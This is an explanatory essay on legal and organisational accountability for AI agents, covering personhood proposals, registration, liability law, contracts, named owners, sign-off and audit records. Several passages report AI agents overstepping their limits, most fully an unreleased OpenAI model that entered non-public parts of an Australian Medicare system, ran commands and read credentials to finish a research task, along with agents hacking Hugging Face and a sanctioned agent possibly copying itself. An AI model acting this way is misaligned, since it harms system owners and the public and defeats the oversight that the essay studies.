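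This is an ingenious way around a hard philosophical question, but there is little evidence that the deterrent would work. Arbel and colleagues refer sceptics to an online simulation but report no results from it. The finance department's agent, which finishes a budget in twenty minutes, may have little use for money it could spend next year. It also has less reason to protect its savings if keeping them depends on the owner's goodwill. Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote that an owner who disliked the agent's private goals might take all the assets out of the company and close it, though she might instead let a profitable agent spend some of the money as a kind of salary.

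The scheme is weakest against break-ins, because an agent needs to show a permission to pay an invoice but not to exploit a flaw in a website. Arbel and colleagues want the law eventually to require agents to register and businesses to check that they have. This would make it harder for an unregistered agent to buy computing power, but it would not stop a registered one from breaking in without showing its credentials. Competition between companies is also a slow remedy for a single, very large harm. Arbel and colleagues promise a reply on catastrophic one-off harms, but their section on objections doesn't contain one.

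### Registration that a court can revoke

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, treat legal personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. An AI agent could be sanctioned without having a vote, and could sign contracts without anyone deciding whether it is conscious. Their precedent is maritime law, which lets a claimant sue a ship itself and lets a court seize and sell it if the owner doesn't appear. Nobody thought that ships were conscious, but claimants could reach a ship in the harbour when its owner was far away or hidden behind other companies, as was often the case.

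Under one proposal, a court could sanction an AI agent by revoking its registered title, which is its right to operate in the economy. Banks, suppliers and other agents would then refuse to deal with it or risk sanctions themselves. The proposal compares this to medieval outlawry, in which a court withdrew the law's protection from an offender.

They describe two ways to organise registration. An individualist register would identify who operates an agent, check the agent's code and perhaps require a deposit, and penalties would fall on the agent that did the harm. A relational register would record who supervises the agent and which organisation it belongs to. After a failure, the supervising agents might also lose some of their capacity, later agents from the same lineage might face closer scrutiny, and the organisation's reputation might suffer. The relational version is closer to how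 a firm would treat the missing lease, because the omission depended as much on who had given the agent access to which records as on the agent itself.

Unlike a fine, revocation works even on an agent that doesn't care about it. Its main difficulty, which reputations share, is that an agent may easily get a new identity. Leibo and colleagues point out that a sanctioned agent might copy itself and obtain new credentials.

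None of this probably requires treating the agent as a person. A government can cancel a car's registration without giving the car legal standing. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) applies the same idea to agents without owners. It proposes that an agent with no clear owner can't register, and that one that outlasts its owner loses its authority when its credential expires, after which every participating service refuses it. This would mostly solve the problem of an agent that pays for its own servers, as long as the services it needs take part. Legal standing would help only if the agent had to hold its own money for victims to collect, and the owner's deposit or insurance could serve that purpose too.

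In the United States, Senator Mark Warner has proposed a milder form of registration. According to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*, he wants a federal registry of trusted agents and wants agents to act like fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests first.

### Whether a liable agent would shield its owner

Critics of legal standing for AI systems fear that companies would use it to avoid liability. Owners would keep the profits, while victims would be left with what *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* calls "assetless AI defendants". The European Parliament raised the idea of "electronic persons" in 2017, and this fear contributed to its rejection, according to *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026).

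Placing an AI agent in a separate company can weaken its owner's incentive to pay for safeguards. Suppose that an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing 1,000,000 in damage, and that a safeguard costing 5,000 a year would prevent it. An owner who is liable for all the damage expects to lose 10,000 a year without the safeguard, so she buys it. If the agent instead belongs to a separate company that holds only 100,000, her expected loss falls to 1,000 a year, and she saves money by not buying the safeguard. Victims can then recover at most a tenth of their loss. The company would need to hold at least 500,000 for the safeguard to be worth its price.

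Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability all the same. They reply that an owner can still lose everything she put into the company, and that courts already make owners pay personally when a company has too little capital, or when they mix its money with their own or use it for fraud. An owner would also remain liable for ordering a wrongful act or negligently building a dangerous system. Limited liability would give people a reason to register their agents. They also argue that making an owner pay for harm she could not have prevented does not deter anyone.

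The owner always controls whether to run the agent at all, a decision this last argument leaves out. If she had to pay for all the damage, she might not use it for tasks where a rare error costs a million. Full liability can therefore reduce harm even when no safeguard exists.

The stronger reply is to require enough money in advance. Leibo and colleagues suggest a "digital peculium", named after the fund a Roman slave owner could give a slave to trade with. The owner's liability was capped at the value of the fund. The modern version would be registered capital or insurance to cover the damage an agent might do. In the example, an insurer covering the full million would have to charge at least 10,000 a year without the safeguard and could charge far less with it, so the owner would once again buy the safeguard. But an insurer would need data on how often agents fail, and a new version of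 an agent may make the old data useless.

Other writers prefer to use existing legal structures. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) argues that if AI systems need corporate structures, any limit on liability should be transparent and subject to the long-standing rules for other companies. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* would give legal agency to the company that operates the system, while keeping humans accountable. Under either approach, the amount of money available to compensate victims matters more to them than whether the agent is legally a person.

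### What courts and legislatures have decided

No law described here gives an AI system legal standing of its own. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia briefly considered the idea in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could apply for the discount after buying his ticket. Another page on the airline's website stated the opposite, and Air Canada refused to pay.

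Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had negligently failed to ensure that the chatbot was accurate. Moffatt received about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Although the decision doesn't bind other courts and the chatbot only answered questions, the case is a clear example of a forum refusing to let a company shift responsibility to its software.

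California has put a similar rule into statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the system caused it autonomously. The defendant can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that somebody else shares the fault. A company can therefore recast Matthias's argument as one about foreseeability, by claiming that no reasonable company would have expected the agent to act as it did.

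The European Union's AI Act mostly sets duties that apply before any harm occurs. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required companies to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. A supplier in the EU who gets an email from an AI colleague with a human name should therefore be able to find out that an AI sent it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems. They must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems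 with uses on the Act's list, such as ranking job applicants or scoring individuals for credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval. Drafting a company's budget is not on the list. A company that breaches these duties can face a large fine, but the fine doesn't go to the person who was harmed.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers compensation for damage caused by defective products, and it expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must bring it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it will apply to products placed on the market after that date. A victim doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume it. A manufacturer can also be liable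 for a defect that appears later, through an update or what the system learns, as long as the manufacturer still controls the product.

These rules close much of the responsibility gap for the people they cover, because they apply whether or not anyone predicted the error. But they cover only individuals who suffer injury, damage to private property or loss of personal data. A bank that lent money on the strength of a faulty budget couldn't claim under the directive and would have to rely on contract or national law. A separate proposal on liability for AI would have made some other claims easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

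### The American bill on hacking by agents

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It followed an incident in July in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes its main provisions:

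- An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer would face civil and criminal liability for failing to build in reasonable safeguards, if it knew or had reason to know that the agent could hack.
- The federal attorney general and those of the states could sue to stop either of them.

Despite that headline, the bill would hold people and companies liable, not the agents. Hawley compares agents to other products whose makers pay for the harm they cause. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that Hawley pushed for strict liability for developers at a Senate hearing the day before. The provisions MeriTalk describes are less strict. A developer with reasonable safeguards would escape liability even if its agent hacked a hospital, and courts would have to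 decide what safeguards are reasonable for a technology that changes every few months. The phrase "recklessly causes" damage is also hard to apply to an agent, because recklessness normally means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. It is unclear how a court would find that state of mind in software unless it looked at the operator's instead.

The bill had not become law when the firm Dickinson Wright published *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) on 9 November. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI. The White House's alternative is a "morally binding" safety pledge by AI companies. At the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal called the pledge unenforceable because a company could stop feeling bound by it. The bill concerns only hacking, so it would not address a missing lease even if it passed.

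### Contracts that make the customer responsible

Legislators are considering making developers pay for AI mistakes, but Dickinson Wright reports that one large developer's updated commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for them.

A term like this binds only those who agreed to it. Jake Moffatt had no contract with whoever supplied Air Canada's chatbot, so a clause between the supplier and the airline could not have reduced his claim. The Product Liability Directive also forbids a company from using a contract to limit its liability to the injured person, and a private agreement wouldn't prevent a prosecution under the Hawley-Murphy bill. But the clause can determine who ultimately bears the loss. If the finance manager's company has to compensate the bank, it may be unable to recover the money from the vendor, even if the vendor knew that its agent often missed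 leases.

Vendors have a reasonable argument for such terms. They can't see how each customer uses an agent, and the manager's firm was better placed to know that the landlord's invoices went to another department. A vendor that had to cover every customer's losses would also charge much more. But a firm can protect only its own budget, while the vendor can correct a flaw for all its customers at once. A clause that puts the whole loss on the customer removes the vendor's direct financial reason to correct flaws. The vendor might still fear losing business, but that fear is weak if competitors use the same terms. Dividing the loss according to what each side could have prevented would give both a reason to take care, though they could end up disputing the division in court.

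### Having someone to question

Even generous liability rules help only if somebody can find out what happened. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, defines accountability almost as Bovens does and finds the questioning, discussion and sanctions all weak for today's AI systems. Makers of network equipment submit to independent tests because nobody will buy a device that fails to connect, and carmakers accept inspections because the law requires them. AI companies don't reliably face such pressure from either the market or the law. Kun adds that audit research has mostly studied how to get information out of a system and neglected the discussion that should follow.

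His example of failure is a school district in Houston, which used a company's secret formula to rate teachers by their pupils' test results. The ratings affected pay and dismissals, but neither the teachers nor the district could learn how the software had produced them, and nobody could be made to explain them. The practice ended after about a decade and a lawsuit by the teachers.

A parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October 2026 went better, though it exposed some of the same weaknesses. In June, during internal training and evaluation, OpenAI had given an unreleased model the task of researching public spending on medicines for skin diseases in communities in the state of Victoria, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. When the model had trouble finding the figures, it accessed non-public parts of a government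 system for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. There it ran commands, read internal files and credentials, and saved its own files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

The committee questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, because it could not usefully question the model. He began with an apology. The most revealing questions were about what people at the company did after the June intrusion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August but told the government only on 10 September, by writing to a publicly listed email address. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand the facts first. Asked why it had not contacted ministers, he said staff had treated the matter as technical and looked for technical counterparts,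 according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. A log of the model's actions would not have explained either decision, and penalising the model would not have made OpenAI notify the government sooner.

Kwon also told the committee that OpenAI now notifies those affected before it fully understands an incident, and that it monitors models in real time during training. He said this had allowed the company to report another intrusion to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. These changes are useful, but the committee had only the company's word for most of them.

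The hearing therefore met most of Bovens's definition. An actor explained itself, a forum questioned it, and the chair, Jo Briskey, passed judgement when she called the incident "utterly unacceptable". OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. There were no formal consequences yet, and the government was still examining whether OpenAI had broken Australian law. So far, the main consequences for the company were damage to its reputation and the more than half a million US dollars a day it said it was spending to search its records for similar incidents.

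The weakest part was the authorities' access to information. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agreed that the Medicare intrusion might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it. A company has a reason to stay silent if it expects a heavy penalty for incidents it reports and none for those it hides. Australia is considering a legal duty to report such incidents, which Kwon said OpenAI would welcome. For the duty to work, the penalty for hiding an intrusion would have to be considerably larger than the penalty for admitting one, because the authorities will discover only some of the hidden intrusions.

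## Named owners, sign-off and records inside organisations

The law mostly settles who pays after a harm, but a firm can decide in advance which of its own people must answer for an AI agent's work. Many firms apparently haven't. Researchers asked business leaders who should answer for a serious error by an AI agent for Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026). According to Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?*, about a quarter of the more than 1,000 leaders surveyed named the employee using the agent, another quarter named that employee's manager, and a similar share named the company's risk team. About 10% blamed the vendor and about 10% were unsure.

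These leaders work at different firms, so their disagreement doesn't prove that people within any one firm disagree. A bank might sensibly hold its risk team responsible, while a small shop might hold the employee responsible. But if colleagues disagree as much as the whole sample does, two chosen at random would name the same party only about one time in five (3 × 0.25² + 0.1² ≈ 0.2). Jeremy Korst, who co-led the study, told Bloomberg that senior leaders most often reply that they have never thought about the question, according to *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?* in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh.

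Surveys of other groups give different answers about who is responsible. Estado de Minas' *Executivos de TI esperam responder por falhas de agentes de IA* (2026) describes a survey of 1,001 senior IT decision-makers at US organisations with more than 1,000 employees. Three in four expected IT leaders to take the blame if an agent broke internal rules, exposed data or harmed a customer. In a survey of workers reported by Startups Magazine, 20% blamed the end user and 18% the IT team, while 39% said nobody is responsible or they didn't know who is. Workato and Asana, the companies behind these surveys, sell software for managing work and AI agents, so they have a commercial interest in alarming results. The questions also differ, since people may expect IT to get the blame without thinking it should.

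Asking for a single culprit may cause some of the disagreement. In the budget case, one employee wrote the agent's instructions, the manager signed the draft, and somebody in IT decided which records the agent could open. In IT Brew's *Who's accountable when there's an AI disaster?* (2025), Nathan Olson of the advisory firm Baker Tilly proposes dividing the duties. The department that uses the agent would answer for its output and for reviewing it. IT would answer for safe use of the tool and data protection, and the legal and risk teams would make sure everyone follows the rules.

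This division is sensible, but it could still leave neither department responsible for the missing lease. Finance would answer for the wrong total, but IT had kept the agent out of the contract register, as its data protection duty may have required. Unless someone is also responsible for deciding which records a budget needs, each department can truthfully report that it did its part.

### An owner who can stop the agent

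The most common proposal is to give every agent a named human owner. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* quotes Daria Hvizdalova, head of AI adoption at the software company Make: "If nobody’s name is on it, it shouldn’t be running." The owner must also have the authority to suspend the agent or change its work. Naming an owner replaces some of what colleagues learn from the analyst's job title, because the sales director then knows whom to call about a strange figure. The owner also takes over a supervisor's duty to notice when a subordinate is doing badly.

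Speed matters more for an agent than for an analyst. Leeron Walter, a vice president at the employee-monitoring company Teramind, described a large US retailer where an employee used AI to automate customer emails. Because the instructions contained a mistake, the agent wrongly told over 18,000 people that their orders had been refunded or cancelled, all within six hours, Entrepreneur reports. That is at least 50 messages a minute. An owner who had stopped the agent ten minutes after it started might have limited the damage to roughly 500 customers. To do so, she would have needed an alert, a working off switch and permission to use it without calling a meeting. (Walter, whose company sells monitoring software, did not name the retailer, so the story is an illustration and nobody outside can check it.)

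Ownership fails when a firm blames people for systems they have no power to control. In the survey of IT leaders, most expected to take the blame, but six in ten agreed that IT had never formally approved most of the agents in use at their organisation. About as many said that their team knew less about how the agents worked than staff in other departments did. Business units and individual employees had deployed a third of the agents without IT's oversight. Nearly a quarter of these leaders thought they would have to resign or step aside after a serious public incident. An IT director in that position resembles the operator in Elish's crumple zone, though she may never have seen the agents involved.

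A better rule comes from Donna Wilczek of the invoicing software company Basware, who told ITPro that accountability follows ownership of the process, "not proximity to the mistake". An executive who approves an agent's role answers for that design, while an employee who reviews one exception answers only for the decision she could really make. The rule protects junior staff, but it can also make the owner someone so senior that they know nothing about the agent. For example, the chief financial officer may own the budget process without knowing that the agent can't access leases.

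Wiles told HCAMag that every agent belongs to a person who will have to answer if it does something wrong, and that firms should make this very clear. This is too optimistic as a description of firms today, given the number of agents that IT never approved. Firms that adopt it as a rule must also keep ownership up to date, because owners change jobs. An agent whose owner left in June will keep drafting budgets in July unless the firm suspends it until someone else accepts ownership. The firm should also check what the owner would lose by switching the agent off, since a manager who would miss a deadline and lose her bonus has a strong reason to let it run.

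Boards seem to have assigned responsibility for AI faster than they have given anyone control over it. TechRadar's *UK businesses are more excited about AI than ever before* describes an IBM survey of more than 3,000 business leaders in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. In the survey, 98% of executives said their firm had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, but only 29% named the ability to halt agents immediately across the firm. The article doesn't make clear whether they already had this ability or wanted it.

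### Limits and referral

A junior analyst knows without reading a policy that he may compile the budget but not send it to the bank. An AI agent's authority is whatever its software permissions allow, so the firm has to specify that authority for each task. ITPro points out that suggesting a reply and sending one carry different risks, and that an agent might safely spot a discrepancy in an invoice but be unsuitable for changing the supplier's payment details.

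AI agents also need limits that catch odd instructions an employee might question. In Walter's other example, a marketing employee at a US electronics company used AI to set and post prices. Because of a mistake in the prompt, the agent listed one of the company's flagship devices at an 85% discount for three hours, and more than 700 customers ordered it. A person told to post that price would probably have asked whether it was right. The company could have set its shop software to block any discount above, say, 30% until a second person approved it.

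The shop software has to enforce the limit. If the limit appears only in the agent's instructions, the agent may overlook it, or a hostile message may cause the agent to ignore it. Even a well-enforced limit covers only the errors somebody thought of. A mistaken discount of 25% would still go through, and so would forty wrong payments of 900 each under a limit of 1,000 per payment. Each of the retailer's emails may have been within the agent's authority, but the retailer had no limit on their number, such as a pause after the first hundred until someone had read a few.

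Firms also need rules for when the agent must stop and pass a case to a person. These rules replace the moment when a human analyst tells the manager that a case is beyond his ability. It is safer to base them on facts that other software can check, such as the amount, whether the supplier is new and whether the firm can reverse the action, than on the agent's own confidence. Several of the models described earlier nearly always report high confidence, so a rule that depends on low confidence would rarely stop them.

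Every referral takes up somebody's time. Suppose the agents in a department produce 200 drafts a day and the rules refer 30% of them to a senior colleague. At six minutes each, those 60 cases take up six hours of the colleague's day, so whoever sets the threshold for referral will soon be under pressure to raise it. The firm must also decide what happens when nobody replies. If the agent carries on after an hour without a reply, cases referred outside office hours will go ahead without review.

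### What a signature certifies

Approval by a person is the most common safeguard. According to Báo Hà Tĩnh, 48% of managers in the Wharton study said AI may do the work but a person must approve it before it takes effect. Another 35% use AI for suggestions or drafts and leave the final decision to people. The remaining 17% let AI act autonomously, with monitoring or spot checks.

Like other cues, a signature is informative because the signer may lose something if it is false. Scientific journals, courts and the developers of the Linux kernel have all had to decide whether software can provide a signature.

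In 2023, soon after researchers began listing ChatGPT as a co-author, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors said that chatbots should not be authors because they can't be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality. The committee, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, already required authors to accept accountability for their work. Authors may use a chatbot but must disclose it. Requiring human authors gives readers someone to question and a journal someone to investigate. It doesn't ensure that each author has checked everything; a statistician, for example, can be an author without having examined the patients.

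In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, as far as she can tell after reasonable inquiry. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), one lawyer did his research with ChatGPT, which produced several fake court decisions. A colleague signed the filing without reading any of the cases it cited. Both lawyers stood by the filing even after the airline's lawyers and the court had failed to find the decisions. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using AI for assistance, but held that lawyers remain responsible for the accuracy of what they file.

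The signature made it easy to find someone to punish, but it was a poor safeguard against the error. Courts have since dealt with hundreds of similar filings, despite the publicity. Nobody knows how many more there would have been without the penalties, or how many lawyers now look up every case because of them.

The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, uses a signature with a narrower meaning. Each contributor adds a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The project's guidance on AI coding assistants forbids AI agents to add that line, because only a person can make the legal certification. The person submitting the code must review it and take full responsibility for it. A separate "Assisted-by" line names the AI tool, so later readers can see that a model helped and which person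 to contact. Because the sign-off covers only the code's origin, the contributor and the maintainers must separately judge whether the code works. The maintainers can reject it and will remember who sent it.

The finance manager's signature is much vaguer than any of these. It could mean that she checked every line, that she compared the totals with last year's, or that she received the file and had no objection. After the landlord's letter, the committee will assume she checked every line, while she will remember only that she received the file and didn't object. A firm can avoid that argument by printing what the signature means next to it, such as "I compared each cost above 10,000 with last year's budget and the contract register." With that wording, she would also have known to look at the leases.

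### Whether anyone reads the drafts

Signing takes a second, so firms can easily require more signatures than staff have time to back with proper checks. Suppose that five agents each produce 40 drafts a day and that a proper check takes six minutes. Reviewing all 200 drafts would take 20 hours, the full working day of two and a half people. A manager with four hours to spare could give each draft 72 seconds. At six minutes each, checking the retailer's 18,000 emails would have taken 1,800 hours.

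She could instead check a random 40 drafts properly. If ten of the day's 200 drafts contain a serious error and her check always finds it, she will catch two on an average day, and the other eight will go out. Random checks are better for measuring the agents' error rate. After a week she will have found about ten errors in the 200 drafts she checked, and will know the rate is around 5%. To catch more errors in the same four hours, she has to choose drafts that are more likely to be wrong or that would do more harm.

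Software developers have already run into this limit. Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Producing More Software. Why Isn’t It Being Used?* (2026) reports that AI has greatly sped up development but that human bottlenecks keep many of the gains from reaching customers. A firm that wants those gains will be tempted to approve software faster.

Even reviewers with enough time may put in less effort as the AI system improves. To test this for *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs each. Some received AI recommendations, whose quality he varied at random. Recruiters with the better system spent less time on the CVs, accepted its choice more readily and were less accurate than those with the worse one. The effect came mainly from experienced recruiters.

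The result is a problem for firms that plan to rely on a person's approval until their agents are good enough to work alone, because the approval may lose its value before then. But this doesn't mean firms should buy worse agents. The recruiters still had to make the decision themselves, and their effort depended on the size of the quality difference and on what they stood to gain. A large enough improvement in the agent will also outweigh the reviewer's loss of attention.

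Making reviewers answer for their accuracy might keep them alert. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied people who monitored a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. They distinguished errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it, from errors of commission, in which people follow the aid despite better information. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of these errors.

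In an earlier experiment with professional pilots, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no clear difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation did double-check it more often and made fewer errors, though careful pilots may simply be more likely to report feeling accountable. A firm can require a review meeting more easily than it can make people feel accountable. The flight experiments also involved instruments that could be read at a glance, whereas a manager who wants to contradict a budget agent has to find and read a lease.

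What the reviewer is held accountable for probably matters too. If her firm counts how many drafts she clears per hour, she is accountable for speed, whatever role the policy gives her. The backlog is visible right away, while the agent's errors will surface months later, if at all.

An approval button can also expose a manager to more blame without improving the work. Accounting Today's *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI* describes four experiments on AI systems with a manual mode, which lets a person take over. People preferred to have a manual mode, even when the AI mode was more efficient and the manual mode cost extra, but having one increased the blame placed on the human. If the same holds for sign-off, a manager with a "reject" button and 72 seconds to review each draft budget would get more blame than a manager with no button, while the budgets would hardly improve.

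A firm can check whether its managers actually review the drafts they approve. Approval times may be enough to show that they don't, since a manager who approved 200 budget drafts in half an hour can't have read them all. If the times are inconclusive, the firm can plant known errors in some drafts and count how many the manager finds, much as airports project images of fake weapons onto luggage scans to test their screeners. A manager who finds 15 of 20 planted errors probably catches somewhere between half and nearly all errors of that kind. The planted errors must resemble the agent's real ones, and somebody must remove any the manager misses before the budget is sent out. Managers should also know that the firm runs such tests, because they might then read every draft as if it contained a planted error.

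### Records and the people who can use them

When the analyst hands over his draft, the manager can ask him what he looked at, and she can ask again in March. With an agent, a record made at the time has to replace that conversation. For the budget, a useful one would fit on half a page:

- the agent's version, its instructions and the person who started the job
- the records it opened, and those it tried to open and couldn't
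- the checks that it left to the reviewer
- what the reviewer saw, what she changed and when she approved it

One line, "contract register: no access", would have been enough to warn the manager about the lease. Software outside the agent should list the records it opened, since a model's own account of its work may be wrong. Notes on a draft are usually too long. Nobody will read a page of them for each of 200 drafts a day, so the failed attempts and unfinished checks belong at the top of the draft itself.

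More than four in ten IT leaders in the Workato survey said they would most like to recover visibility into what agents do in their systems. Almost a third chose the ability to audit and reverse an agent's actions, and about three in ten chose a clear definition of who is responsible.

As Bovens's definition implies, even a complete log doesn't make anyone accountable by itself. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, state that accountability requires authority, traceability and consequences, and a log supplies only traceability. Suppose the agent's log shows that it never opened the contract register. If the finance committee can't demand the log, or can't question whoever restricted the agent's access, no one has to answer for the omission. If the committee can do both but there are no consequences, IT has no more reason to fix the access than before.

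In some firms, AI incidents prompt questioning but few consequences. TechRadar reports that 80% of respondents to the IBM survey said an AI-related incident had reached their board or top executives in the past year, but only 40% of those organisations said they would change their AI policy or governance in response. Other firms would avoid outside questions. In the Workato survey, almost half of the IT leaders thought their board would demand an external audit after a serious incident, while more than a third said their organisation would try to resolve it without disclosure, in which case a log that only the firm can open would be of little use to a customer.

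Research on human-AI teams often leaves out facts needed to judge who was accountable. Shi and colleagues found 419 papers by title and abstract and read 86 of them in full. Only 20 of the 86 specified who could see the AI system's output. This matters a lot in the budget case, because if the agent's warning about the register appeared on an IT administrator's screen and never reached the manager, it would be unfair to ask her why she ignored it.

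The word "team" also didn't reliably indicate what a paper studied. Of 27 papers about one person working with one AI system, 14 used the language of teams or collaboration, as did 20 of 23 papers about groups of human peers. Shi and colleagues contrast a doctor who uses AI support to review videos of lesions with an intensive care team that coordinates with an AI agent. Both count as human-AI teaming, but only the intensive care study directly shows how several clinicians divide their work. Of 74 papers that looked like core evidence from their abstracts, 36 no longer did after a full reading.

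The audit covers 86 papers chosen to include varied arrangements and expose such problems, so its proportions don't describe the field as a whole. Only 24 of the papers were read by more than one coder, which leaves room for individual judgement in the rest. Still, the audit is a good reason to be careful with the experiments on review. An experiment with a recruiter working alone on a list of CVs can show how her effort changes, but not whether two managers who both have to sign a budget will each leave the checking to the other, which is a likely way for a second signature to fail.

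### Official guidance

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority made several of these procedures official advice in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026. The authority advises firms to limit an agent's tools and access before deployment, and to allocate responsibility among people inside the firm and at its suppliers. It also advises them to define checkpoints at which a person must approve an action, particularly if the action is risky or hard to reverse. It notes that people come to trust automation too much, and asks firms to check whether their human oversight still works.

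That last request separates the framework from policies that only require a human "in the loop", because a firm can't satisfy the request by pointing to a signature. But the framework is voluntary, and each firm names its own owners and judges its own reviews. It gives an outsider who suspects that nobody read the budget no new right to ask. The bank that lent on the faulty figures could get that right through a contract requiring the firm to state who reviewed the forecast and how, and to produce the review record if the loan goes bad.
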